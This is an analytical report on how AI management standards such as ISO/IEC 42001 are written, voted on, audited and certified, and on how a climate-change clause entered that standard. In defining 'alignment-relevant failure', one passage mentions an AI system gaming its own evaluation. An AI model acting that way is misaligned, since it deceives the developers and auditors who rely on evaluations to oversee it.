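# Cross-cutting policy requirements in AI safety standards and their effect on scrutiny of serious failures

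## How AI standards are written, audited and enforced

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed rules for a product, a service or a way of working. Following one is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it, which happens often. The best-known standard for artificial intelligence is a management system standard, which sets rules for how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a product performs. Companies that build or use AI hire auditors to check whether they meet the standard, then show the certificate to their customers.

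Some requirements in AI standards have no special connection with AI. Standards bodies put these cross-cutting requirements into standards on many subjects to serve a separate policy aim, such as action on climate change or access for disabled people. There may be good reasons for them, but one worry is that they take up attention auditors would otherwise give to the ways AI could fail disastrously. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of who writes the standards, which sentences in them are binding, and who checks compliance.

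### Who writes the text

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, write the relevant international standards. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. ISO and IEC work together on information technology, and their joint AI committee wrote the AI management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

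Experts nominated by national bodies draft ISO/IEC standards, and the national bodies vote on them. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for committees, sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was developed under an earlier edition). Countries that have signed up to work on a committee are its participating members. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and at least four or five of them must promise experts. The experts write a working draft, and the committee comments on successive drafts until its chair judges that there is consensus, meaning no sustained opposition on matters of substance from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. Every national body then has twelve weeks to vote on the draft and, if the committee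 makes technical changes after that vote, usually another six weeks to vote on the final version.

A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions are not counted, so when only participating members vote, the limit on votes against is the stricter condition, and a draft with 70% support fails. A vote against is not counted either unless the country supports it with technical comments. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's officers discuss them with the country and, if they cannot agree, refer the matter to the technical management board above them. A country that thinks a clause does not belong in an AI standard must therefore give technical reasons for its vote against to count.

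The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Their standards have more force in Europe than ISO's do. Every member country must adopt a European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains. Votes are weighted by country, and approval requires 71% of the weighted votes, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*. CEN's *Voting policy* sets out separate approval criteria for standards requested by the European Commission. Since July 2023, the national bodies of the European Economic Area have made the decisions on that work, under an arrangement announced by CEN-CENELEC (2023).

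People without a national vote can still influence a standard's wording. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first European standard for the AI Act from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings, though the European Commission describes them as observers who do not draft. CEN can also adopt an ISO standard in full under agreements between the European and international bodies.

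### Which sentences bind

In Part 2 of the Directives, ISO/IEC (2021) give certain verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" a permission. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature. They may include only requirements that someone can objectively verify, and may not use phrases like "sufficiently strong".

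A note cannot contain "shall", "should" or "may". It helps the reader, but the document has to be usable without it. Guidance is longer advice on how to meet a requirement. Drafters usually write it with "should" and put it in an annex or a separate document.

An auditor can record a nonconformity when an organisation fails to do what a "shall" demands, but not when it ignores a note. A nonconformity is the formal finding that an organisation has not met a requirement. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, has two sentences on climate change. One requires the organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and the other is a note that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change.

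### ISO/IEC 42001

India has adopted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services containing AI. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and the requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
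|---|---|
| 4 Context | Identify the issues and interested parties that matter, its own role (developer, user and so on), and the boundaries of the system |
| 5 Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6 Planning | Define how it will assess and treat AI risks and assess impacts on people and societies; set objectives |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
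| 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments planned under clause 6 |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor, run internal audits, hold management reviews |
| 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes |

The headings in ISO/IEC 42001 will be familiar to readers of ISO's standards for quality or information security. ISO requires all its management system standards to use a common text, a template of clause titles, definitions and sentences that it calls the "harmonized structure". Committees add material on their own subjects. In ISO/IEC 42001, the additions include the AI risk assessment and the AI system impact assessment.

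An audit is most likely to touch on a dangerous failure under clause 6. The organisation first sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, assesses their possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates a realistic likelihood where applicable, and ranks the results. After it chooses treatments, designated management must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. A separate impact assessment covers the potential consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The auditor can check that all of this took place and that the records are consistent, but the organisation decides which risks are tolerable.

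Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, from AI policy and data to suppliers and customers. A control is a measure that changes or maintains a risk. Some involve paperwork, such as documenting the tools used for the system, while others are closer to the system's behaviour, such as defining verification and validation measures and specifying criteria for their use. Each control contains a "shall", and the annex is "normative", which normally means that it is binding. Under its opening paragraph, however, an organisation need not use every control. The organisation must still work out which controls its risks require, check them against the list in case it has missed any, and write a statement of applicability, which records the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A company that buys in all its AI and trains nothing might exclude the control on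 preparing data. It could also add controls that are not in the annex.

Annex B gives guidance on each control. It too is normative, but it uses "should", and an organisation does not have to justify departing from it.

Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls. However, neither can opt out of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, including the climate sentence in clause 4. An organisation must decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI, though it may decide that it is not.

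### From company to accreditation body

ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. Certification bodies, which are private firms, audit an organisation and decide whether it conforms. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, is a convenient example because it has published who checked whom.

AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. The auditor was Schellman Compliance, a certification body, according to AWS's customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. A year later, AWS underwent a surveillance audit, the periodic check that a certified organisation still conforms to the standard. Patil reported in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the audit produced no findings.

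Accreditation bodies approve and oversee certification bodies. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States accredits Schellman. Most countries with such a system have one national accreditation body, but a certification body can hold accreditation from several countries. BSI (2026), for example, announced that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch bodies.

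Certification bodies must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, whatever kind of management system they audit. In July 2025, ISO published a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, on the grounds that auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge and clear rules (ISO, 2025). AWS received its first certificate before the supplement was published. Other rules set the number of auditor days a certification must take.

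At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies evaluate one another so that a certificate issued in one country is accepted in others. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for management systems until it closed on 1 January 2026, though AWS's page still names it. Its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, also took over the equivalent body for laboratories, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Existing accreditations carried over. The new body has used the short name Global ACI since April 2026 and includes accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

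How much a customer can learn from a certificate at the bottom of this chain depends first on its scope, which the certified organisation sets for itself. The certificate that A-LIGN (2025) issued to the software firm Automation Anywhere names both a scope and a statement of applicability, and a reader needs both to know what the auditors examined. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist wrote that Schellman completed the process in under three months and found no nonconformities. That could reflect a well-run system or an undemanding audit. Readers cannot tell which from this company announcement, because it does not describe how the auditors divided their time.

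Even a demanding audit would assess how a company manages AI risk, not how its products perform. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the certificate holders. The certificate is evidence that an outsider has examined the company's risk management, but Bologa points out that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

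### Four instruments that are easy to confuse

ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable management standard enforced through commercial pressure, which does not require a regulator. A company that fails to correct serious nonconformities can lose its certificate and, as a result, some of its customers.

A European harmonised standard, which is unrelated to ISO's "harmonized structure", has legal force behind it. The European Commission requests the standard, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission reviews the result. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its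 publication in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

The harmonised standards now in preparation cover "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a voluntary code of practice instead, and following it brings no presumption of compliance. This matters for catastrophic failures of the most capable models, because the standards with the most legal force were not written mainly for those models.

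Voluntary frameworks are even less strict. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is advice that organisations can use as they see fit, and it has no official certificate. It is also easier for one government to change than an ISO standard, because removing a sentence from an ISO standard would need the agreement of many countries. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revision is in progress.

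Finally, developers of the most capable models write frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Each company can rewrite its own framework. Unlike general management standards, these frameworks cover catastrophic risk directly.

### The dilution claim

The worry about cross-cutting requirements can be stated as a testable claim. The dilution claim is that such requirements in AI standards reduce scrutiny of catastrophic failures and alignment-relevant failures. A catastrophic failure is an AI-related event that causes mass casualties, comparable damage or lasting loss of human control. An alignment-relevant failure is a case where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended, for example by gaming its own evaluation. The dilution claim depends on four premises, all of which must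 hold.

1. Requirements enter AI standards without a test of whether they are relevant to AI. A committee that had weighed a requirement and found it useful for AI would be a counterexample.
2. Audit attention is limited and does not grow with the requirements. If every new requirement brought its own auditor hours and expertise, there would be nothing to compete for.
3. Attention therefore moves from older requirements to newer ones. This can fail even when the first two premises hold, since an auditor may be able to deal with a new requirement in a couple of minutes.
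4. What loses the attention is scrutiny of catastrophic or alignment-relevant failures that would otherwise have taken place. An auditor who was never going to examine whether a model games its evaluations has no such scrutiny to give up.

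## What makes a requirement cross-cutting

Testing the dilution claim requires first deciding which requirements in an AI standard are cross-cutting. The climate requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 clearly is. Information security is harder to classify because almost every organisation needs it, but it also plainly belongs in an AI standard.

A cross-cutting requirement is one that a standards body puts in standards on many subjects to serve a policy aim outside the subject of the standard in question. The same sentence can therefore be cross-cutting in one standard and ordinary in another. A joint IAF/ISO communiqué (2024) listed 31 management system standards that ISO was amending to add the climate sentence. Climate is outside the subject of the standards on anti-bribery, adventure tourism and security printing, but it is part of the subject of ISO 14001, the standard on environmental management.

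A requirement can be broad without being cross-cutting. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 can cover anything from an unfair loan refusal to a mass-casualty attack, but it is part of the standard's own subject, because the standard exists to manage the effects of AI systems.

"Cross-cutting" also means something different from "horizontal". ISO/IEC call a document horizontal if other committees have to take it into account when they write their own. Such a document may supply shared terms, symbols or principles to keep standards coherent, and a shared vocabulary helps each standard cover its own subject.

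### The origin test and the substitution test

A useful start is to test a requirement's text in two ways, by where it came from and by how it reads, because people can agree on these more easily than on what the requirement is for.

The origin test is whether the text came from outside the committee that wrote the standard. For a management system standard, a reader can check this against ISO's common text. Drafters can check it more easily because, under the rules in ISO/IEC (2021), a committee shows the common text in blue and its own additions in black from the start of drafting. The published standard need not keep the colours.

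The origin test has to look at who decided on the words of a requirement, because the committee named on the document may not have chosen them. ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS) management systems* (2024), the climate amendment to the road traffic standard, names the road traffic committee as the body that prepared it. The same sentence of the foreword adds that the committee did so in accordance with a resolution of ISO's Technical Management Board, which sits above the committees.

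The substitution test is whether the sentence would read the same if "cocoa" or "road traffic" replaced "AI". ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a 2023 ballot draft of the common text, has "XXX" wherever a committee must insert its own subject. The climate sentence contains no "XXX", so committees have nothing to replace. It appears word for word in the road traffic amendment and in the cocoa amendment, which Indonesia's national standards body, BSN, printed in both languages as *Kakao berkelanjutan dan tertelusur* (2024).

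A sentence that meets both tests is only a candidate. It is cross-cutting if it also serves a separate policy aim.

### Clauses 4.1 and 4.2, sentence by sentence

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's circumstances, and clause 4.2 covers its interested parties, the people and organisations with a stake in what it does. Together they contain five sentences with "shall". The table paraphrases these sentences in order and compares them with ISO's template. The paraphrases are based on the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

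| What the organisation has to do | From outside the AI committee? | Same for cocoa? | Separate policy aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1: Determine the external and internal issues that affect its AI management system | Yes | Yes, after changing "AI" | No |
| 4.1: Determine whether climate change is a relevant issue | Yes | Yes, word for word | Yes |
| 4.1: Consider the intended purpose of its AI systems | No | No | No |
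| 4.1: Determine its roles with respect to those systems | No | No | No |
| 4.2: Determine its interested parties, what they require, and which of those requirements the system will address | Yes | Yes, after changing "AI" | No |

Intended purpose gets a "no" because a sentence about the intended purpose of cocoa, though grammatical, would be of little use to a cocoa grower, who knows what the beans are for. A language model, by contrast, can draft birthday greetings or screen job applicants, and these uses carry different risks. The substitution test works only if the reader checks that the new sentence would be useful as well as grammatical.

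Only the climate sentence is cross-cutting. The sentence before it already covers every issue that affects the management system, including climate change where relevant. IAF and ISO accept this, writing that the overall intent of the two clauses had not changed and that many organisations would already be taking climate change into account.

The climate question is there because of climate policy, though answering it may well help an AI company. In the background to its draft, ISO explained that its members had signed a declaration in 2021 to combat climate change through standards, and that management system standards "have the capacity to induce change". If the clause already covered climate change, one could reasonably object that the new sentence only spells out an example and serves the AI management system just as the rest of the clause does. But an AI company might have more to fear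 from export controls or electricity prices, and neither has a sentence of its own.

By this count, three of the five sentences (60%) are common text and one (20%) is cross-cutting. Each sentence with "shall" counts once, including any list it introduces, and notes do not count. Other rules give very different results. The common share rises to five out of seven (71%) if the three list items in clause 4.2 are counted separately. It falls to four out of sixteen (25%) if every sentence is counted, including those in the notes, because the AI committee wrote long notes about roles and context.

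None of these figures describes the whole standard. Clause 6, for instance, has far more material on AI. The 60% is also not the share of outside policy in these two clauses, since most of the common text simply sets up a management system.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI committee required developers to record the electricity they use to train models. The requirement would fail the substitution test, even if it aimed to limit climate change, because cocoa growers do not train models. It would pass if it were reworded as a duty to record the energy used in production.

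The origin test gives no clear result for a clause on training energy. ISO/IEC's 2026 Directives include climate impact among the principles for justifying a management system standard. Under this principle, a standard should help an organisation determine its potential effects on the climate and ensure that the organisation aims to avoid or reduce the harmful ones. The equivalent list in ISO/IEC's 2021 rules did not include climate impact. A committee that wrote a training-energy clause in response would have taken the aim from the Directives but chosen the wording itself.

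Under the definition, the clause would not be cross-cutting, because it could appear only in AI standards. It would apply a general aim to a feature of AI, and the committee would have had to think about AI to write it. The existing climate sentence is a poor substitute. IAF/ISO described the additions as concerning how climate change affects a management system's ability to achieve its results, so a developer could address the sentence by considering floods at its data centres without ever looking at its electricity use.

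If a blind applicant cannot use an AI hiring tool, whether a requirement to fix the problem is cross-cutting depends on the cause. If the application form does not work with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud, the fault would be the same on an online shop's website, so the requirement is cross-cutting. In Europe, accessibility law backs such requirements.

Now suppose that the form works, but the tool scores video interviews partly on eye contact. The model gives the blind applicant a lower score, and an ordinary check of the form would not reveal this. A requirement to test for this fault is a requirement about AI. Both faults could come up in the impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001. The company would therefore still have to consider blind applicants if a cross-cutting accessibility requirement were deleted, but it might be less likely to think of them.

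**Information security of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A general duty to protect confidential information would use the same words for model weights as for a chocolate maker's recipes, and a committee may well borrow that wording. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definition of information security from a general security standard.

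This requirement can thus meet both tests, but it is not cross-cutting, because a developer that loses its weights also loses control over who uses its AI system and how. For the most capable models, weight theft is one of the more direct routes to a catastrophic failure. A reviewer who deleted every sentence that would also suit a cocoa standard could remove a requirement that is very important for AI safety.

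**Fundamental rights.** Fundamental rights are part of the subject of a standard written to support the EU's AI Act, because protecting them is one of the Act's stated purposes. A bare duty to respect them would be cross-cutting, since it would come from law rather than from a standards committee, and cocoa companies also have to respect privacy and avoid discrimination.

Whether a requirement is cross-cutting also depends heavily on how the committee writes it. A duty to measure whether a system makes more errors about one ethnic group than another comes from rights law, but it would make no sense in a standard for cocoa. A general statement about rights, in a standard with no link to the Act, would be closer to cross-cutting, though reasonable people could classify it either way.

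### Where the tests disagree

The duty to measure errors by ethnic group came from outside but is worded specifically for AI. A requirement can also come from the AI committee and have nothing specific to AI in it. Clause 4.4 of ISO's template requires an organisation to establish, implement, maintain and continually improve its management system. The AI committee added that the organisation must document the system, a requirement that would equally suit a standard on another subject, such as cocoa.

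The tests disagree because they provide evidence about different things. A requirement's origin helps show whether AI experts had a chance to judge its relevance, which is the subject of the dilution claim's first premise. Even when a requirement comes from outside, the experts may have examined it and found it useful.

The substitution test shows whether a requirement's wording points the reader to anything particular to AI, but not how an organisation will respond. A cocoa grower identifying issues that affect its management system might name drought, while an AI developer might name a new ban on certain uses of AI. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 encourages AI-specific answers by telling organisations to concentrate on features unique to AI when they apply the requirements.

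Where the results conflict, the classification has to depend on the requirement's aim. Evidence of that aim is usually in the resolutions and drafts behind the text. Sometimes no record will explain why a committee wanted a sentence, and the classification will stay uncertain.

### How much each text demands

Cross-cutting texts also differ in force. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. **A duty to act.** The organisation has to do something about the matter, such as make an interface work with a screen reader. ISO/IEC 42001 has no duty of this kind that names climate change.
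2. **A duty to determine relevance.** The climate sentence is of this kind, and the answer may be "no".
3. **A note.** The climate note in clause 4.2 is not binding.
4. **Guidance.** Some of it is addressed to the people who write standards and not to the organisations that follow them.

A duty to determine whether an issue is relevant can require very little. ISO pointed out in its guidance to committees that "determine" does not specifically require documented evidence of conformity. Levinson (2024), who has little sympathy for climate policy in standards, noted with relief that the amendments do not require commitment to a "climate agenda".

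An organisation has more to do if the answer is "yes". Under clause 6.1.1, it has to consider the issues it identified in clause 4.1 when it determines its risks and opportunities, and then plan how to address them. For example, a company that decides heatwaves threaten its data centres has to account for that threat in its planning. The same sentence might therefore require anything from two minutes' work to a full project, depending on the company.

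The note in clause 4.2 adds no such series of tasks. Even without the note, a company whose major customer wants emissions figures would have to determine whether that is a relevant requirement, because the binding sentence above the note covers all interested parties.

Guidance can be even further removed from an audit. ISO's *Guidelines for addressing climate change in standards* (Guide 84) is advice for standards developers, and certification auditors do not audit AI companies against it. It could still affect a company later if a committee followed the advice and wrote a new requirement. The climate principle in the Directives works in the same indirect way. In June 2026, ISO expected to publish a revised version of Guide 84 that October, according to JSA's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), a bilingual edition of the management board's newsletter.

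These differences matter for any claim about accretion, the gradual build-up of requirements in a standard when additions are easier to make than removals. Of the four climate texts in and around ISO/IEC 42001 (the sentence, the note, Guide 84 and the principle in the Directives), only the sentence binds a certified company. The 62 additions across the 31 amended standards are 31 notes and one sentence repeated 31 times. A company certified to three of the standards has to answer the question for each of its three management systems, though some of the thinking will carry over.

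A simple count can also understate the work added. One accessibility duty that takes days of testing creates more work than all 31 notes, yet it would count as a single addition. Anyone measuring how requirements accumulate should count binding duties separately from notes and guidance, then look at how much work each duty creates.

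## How a climate clause entered the AI management standard

The climate sentence in ISO/IEC 42001 began as a pledge that ISO's members made in September 2021. ISO wrote the sentence for all its management system standards rather than for AI, and added it to their common text just as the AI standard was nearing publication. This history matters to the dilution claim, whose first premise is that requirements enter AI standards without anyone checking whether they are relevant to AI.

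### From a pledge to a draft sentence

BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification, proposed the pledge, according to its *Transforming Standards for Net Zero* (2025). ISO's General Assembly adopted it as the London Declaration. All of ISO's member bodies, more than 160, approved it, according to Nigel Croft's *Managing a changing climate* (2024). From 2021 to 2023, Croft chaired the group that coordinates ISO's management system standards, so he saw much of what followed firsthand.

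In the declaration, ISO promised that its standards would "accelerate the successful achievement of the Paris Agreement" and of UN goals on development and adaptation. It also promised to bring climate science into the development of all new and revised standards, even those on subjects remote from the climate, and to help civil society and the people most vulnerable to climate change take part.

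A pledge by standards bodies does not bind companies. To turn the pledge into text, ISO's Technical Management Board drew up an action plan and set up a task force, which asked the Joint Technical Coordination Group (JTCG) to propose changes to the common text. The JTCG consists of the chairs and managers of the committees responsible for management system standards, who would have to work with the result themselves. The JTCG consulted ISO's climate committee, and the JTCG's leaders put the work at two years in a statement in APCER's *What changes will be made to Management Systems standards* (2023).

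The JTCG agreed to add the sentence in clause 4.1 and the note in clause 4.2. In the guidance printed beside these additions, ISO advised committees to consider "how climate change can be relevant" to their standards, but did not suggest that they first ask whether it was relevant.

On 27 April 2023, ISO told all its committees that they were required to look at their standards "through the climate action lens" (ISO, 2023). Consultants had scored every ISO publication for its relevance to climate action and the effect its use could have. They then listed the standards to revise first. These were relevant to climate action, came from high-emission sectors, and still had a low or medium effect. The list includes standards on coal analysis, solid biofuels, moped engines and window insulation.

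The list contains no management system standards. The consultants separately recommended revising "certain" of them. They also suggested information technology as a further sector to prioritise, so their work doesn't support the idea that climate is irrelevant to computing. When the letter went out, ISO's management board had not yet discussed these recommendations, but ISO's members had already been voting for five weeks on a proposal to put the same words into every management system standard.

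### The ballot and the board's decision

The vote ran from 24 March to 16 June 2023. ISO sent its members the whole common text, with the two additions highlighted, as a draft called Guide 83. ISO explained that a change to the common text needed the same level of approval as an international standard, so it followed the procedure for a draft standard, which it said would provide "the same legitimacy".

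In ISO's favour, every member body could vote and comment, including those with no experts on the AI committee. But they were voting on whether the climate clause belonged in management system standards generally. A country that considered it useful in farming and pointless in software could say so in its comments, but it had only one vote for both.

The management board approved the additions in Brisbane on 19 September 2023, in Resolution 75/2023 (ISO, *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2023*, 2023). The board noted "comments and concerns" from its own members but did not record what they were, and the resolution gives no count of the members' ballot. After three months of comments, the approved wording was identical to the March draft.

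Instead, the board asked ISO's staff to address the ballot comments in a joint announcement with the accreditation forum IAF. The announcement included a warning against disproportionate audits. Explaining a text can be a reasonable response to criticism, especially from critics worried about how auditors would read it, but it doesn't address the objection that the sentence should not be in a particular standard.

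The board also told the staff to amend "automatically" and "without delay" all existing management system standards that contain requirements. ISO changed the common text in November 2023, according to Croft.

### The rule that binds committees to the common text

Decisions about the common text reach individual standards through ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021). This rule is best known as Annex SL, after the annex to ISO's supplement to the Directives that used to contain it.

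The rule is now in Annex Q, though many people in the field still say "Annex SL". It moved when ISO and IEC merged their rulebooks and supplements into a single edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026 under the timetable in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026).

A committee may add as much material on its own subject as it likes. Changing or deleting the common text is a "deviation", which ISO/IEC permit only in exceptional circumstances. The procedure works as follows:

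1. The committee must be unable to apply the text, for reasons specific to its subject.
2. Its members must reach consensus on the deviation.
3. It submits a report of its changes and deletions with the draft that goes out to national bodies, and a final report with the text for publication.
4. The JTCG and ISO/IEC's editors may give advice. The committee has to consider it and respond to comments, but they cannot reject the deviation.

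The AI committee would have to show that the climate sentence cannot be applied in an AI standard before dropping it from the next revision of ISO/IEC 42001. That would be difficult, because any organisation can ask whether climate change is relevant to it, and "no" is an acceptable answer.

The committee might argue more convincingly that the question is not worth an AI company's time. But the anti-bribery committee could say the same about its own standard, so the objection is not really specific to AI. A committee with a general objection has to take it to the JTCG, the group that proposed the sentence. The rule therefore covers only whether a committee can use the common text, not whether the text is useful enough to include.

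The rule may be less strict in practice, since the committee makes the final decision. If the AI experts agreed to delete the sentence and were willing to defend a weak justification, neither the JTCG nor the editors could overrule them. But they would still need consensus, two reports and replies to their critics, whereas keeping the sentence would require no action.

### The last weeks of ISO/IEC 42001

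The AI standard was almost finished when the board met in Brisbane, and the two timetables overlapped.

| Date (2023) | Common text | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | The board approves the sentence and the note | |
| 22 September | | Date of the final draft |
| 6 October | | National bodies start voting on the final draft |
| November | ISO changes the common text | Voting continues |
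| 1 December | | Voting ends |
| December | | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

A marked-up copy of the final draft shows that editors were still adjusting the wording in late September. They changed "need to" to "should" in the introduction, for example, but did not add the climate text. In the version that went to the vote, clause 4.1 has nothing about climate between the general duty to determine relevant issues and the AI committee's own sentence on the intended purpose of AI systems. Clause 4.2 has no note after its list of three duties.

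The published standard has both additions, in the same places as in ISO's template, so someone inserted them after the final draft had gone out. Croft broadly confirms this, saying that ISO/IEC 42001 and a healthcare standard, ISO 7101, were the first to adopt the new text, while they were "still in the final stages of drafting". Unless ISO and IEC circulated a corrected draft during the vote, national bodies approved a version without the climate sentence.

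This is less irregular than it sounds, because the board had decided 17 days before voting opened and ISO's members had already voted separately on the wording. If the editors had left the sentence out, ISO would have had to amend the new standard within weeks. Still, the ballot on the AI standard gave nobody a chance to object to the sentence being in that standard.

There is no known public record of the AI committee debating the sentence. It could have done so, since committees do much of their work in private and the AI committee's leaders may have joined the JTCG's discussions. But the dates leave little time for a proper debate after the board's decision, and any earlier debate would have been about a proposal the committee had no power to settle.

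The final draft gives some idea of what the AI experts themselves considered important. In a note to clause 4.1, they listed five kinds of external issue that an organisation might consider: legal requirements, regulators' decisions, incentives, culture and ethics, and competition. Climate is not among them, although the list is expressly incomplete. The committee did include environmental impact among eleven possible objectives in Annex C, which is not binding. On its own, therefore, the committee treated the environment as something an organisation might choose to work on.

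For this one sentence, the evidence favours the first premise of the dilution claim. ISO tested whether the sentence suited management systems in general, but there is no evidence that anyone tested whether it suited AI. A good defence is that the sentence requires each company to decide for itself whether climate change is relevant. No committee could have decided this for both a developer with data centres on a flood plain and a two-person firm that resells a chatbot, because their answers should differ.

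### Thirty-one amendments and two guides

The other standards followed quickly. On 22 February 2024, ISO (2024) told members of its food safety committee that amendments to 31 standards, including their own ISO 22000, would come out "tomorrow". The members were not asked to act and had nothing left to decide. They could hardly have been surprised, because the board had announced the automatic amendments five months earlier.

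ISO provided the amendments free of charge. It would normally have waited for each standard's next revision, after which certified organisations get three years to adapt. Instead, Croft described a "fast-track" plan, agreed with IAF, under which auditors would take up the new text at their next scheduled visit. *Climate change*, by the Swiss certification body Swiss Safety Center, calls the measure "somewhat hectic and unconventional" by ISO's usual standards and supposes that the London Declaration had made some visible step necessary.

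ISO never published Guide 83, the draft it used for the members' ballot, and deleted the project on 14 February 2026. The deletion does not affect the climate sentence, which is in the common text and in the standards themselves.

Guide 84, the advice for standards developers, is still active. The first edition dates from 2020, and the second was due in October 2026. ISO gave more space in a draft of the second edition, dated 17 December 2025, to adaptation (adjusting to the effects of climate change) alongside cutting emissions. It also added material on finance and on differences between countries.

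Two passages in this draft could matter for AI standards. ISO tells committees that failing to consider climate change "can be a valid reason to start the revision of a standard". It also says that the next edition of Guide 82, on sustainability, is intended to include principles for assessing climate impacts in standards that involve digital technologies. The AI committee may therefore receive more climate advice.

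### Is the sentence only a clarification?

ISO justifies the sentence as making an existing duty explicit. ISO and the IAF wrote in their joint announcement that the new words ensure that nobody overlooks climate change. This raises the question of why ISO needed a resolution, a ballot and 31 amendments if nothing had changed.

Whether anything changed depends on the company. A cloud provider whose data centres are at risk from heatwaves, for example, already had to identify that risk under the old clause before 2024, so for this company the sentence is a clarification.

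The new sentence adds a very light duty for the companies to which climate change matters least. Under the old clause, a small software consultancy whose work climate change does not affect had to determine which issues were relevant, but it could do so properly without mentioning the climate. Now it must decide whether climate change is relevant.

IAF and ISO come close to conceding this in the same announcement, where they call climate change important enough "to require organizations to consider it now". Other descriptions are mixed. In the statement APCER published, the JTCG's leaders wrote that determining relevant issues was "not a new requirement", but also called the change a "wake-up call" for organisations that had not yet thought about the climate. Swiss Safety Center announces "two new requirements" at the top of its page but explains further down that they are not new. ISO's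 draft of Guide 84 also refers to "new requirements", although the sentence is about writing standards and may mean duties on committees.

According to Croft, IAF treated the amendments as clarifications because the overall intent had not changed, and so saw no need for a full three-year transition. Certified organisations did not need new certificates either. If ISO and IAF had called the sentence a new requirement, the fast track would have been much harder to justify. Calling the amendments clarifications was still not dishonest, since a three-year transition would have been absurd for a question that many companies can answer in minutes.

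The best reason to add the clause is that a reminder can change what people do even when it adds little to their obligations. There is some evidence that this one did. In April and May 2025, BSI surveyed British organisations that use the amended standards and received 761 responses. About a third of respondents had not previously considered climate change, and 90% of that group said they had now done so or would in future. Of those that identified climate change as an issue, 57% reported updating their approach as a direct result of the amendments.

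The most common change was to update policies or documentation (62%), while 34% were adapting their operations to become more resilient. A reminder is meant to reach organisations like the one whose managing director told BSI that the issue "could get missed" if it were not in the quality standard. That company has no offices or vehicles and does not use the environmental standard.

These figures probably overstate the effect. BSI proposed the London Declaration and sells standards and audits, so it has an interest in good results. Respondents described their own behaviour, and the 90% combines those who had acted with those who only intended to. The survey had no comparison group of organisations without the amendments, and all twelve people BSI interviewed at length came from organisations that had made changes. BSI also analysed 114 audit reports, which could have provided firmer evidence,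 but it published no separate figures from them.

Even a much smaller effect would show that the sentence is not pointless. It would also mean that the sentence takes up some of companies' attention, because they would be spending time on climate change that they would not otherwise have spent. Supporters who say the sentence works therefore cannot answer the dilution claim by saying that it takes no attention, though the amount may be trivial.

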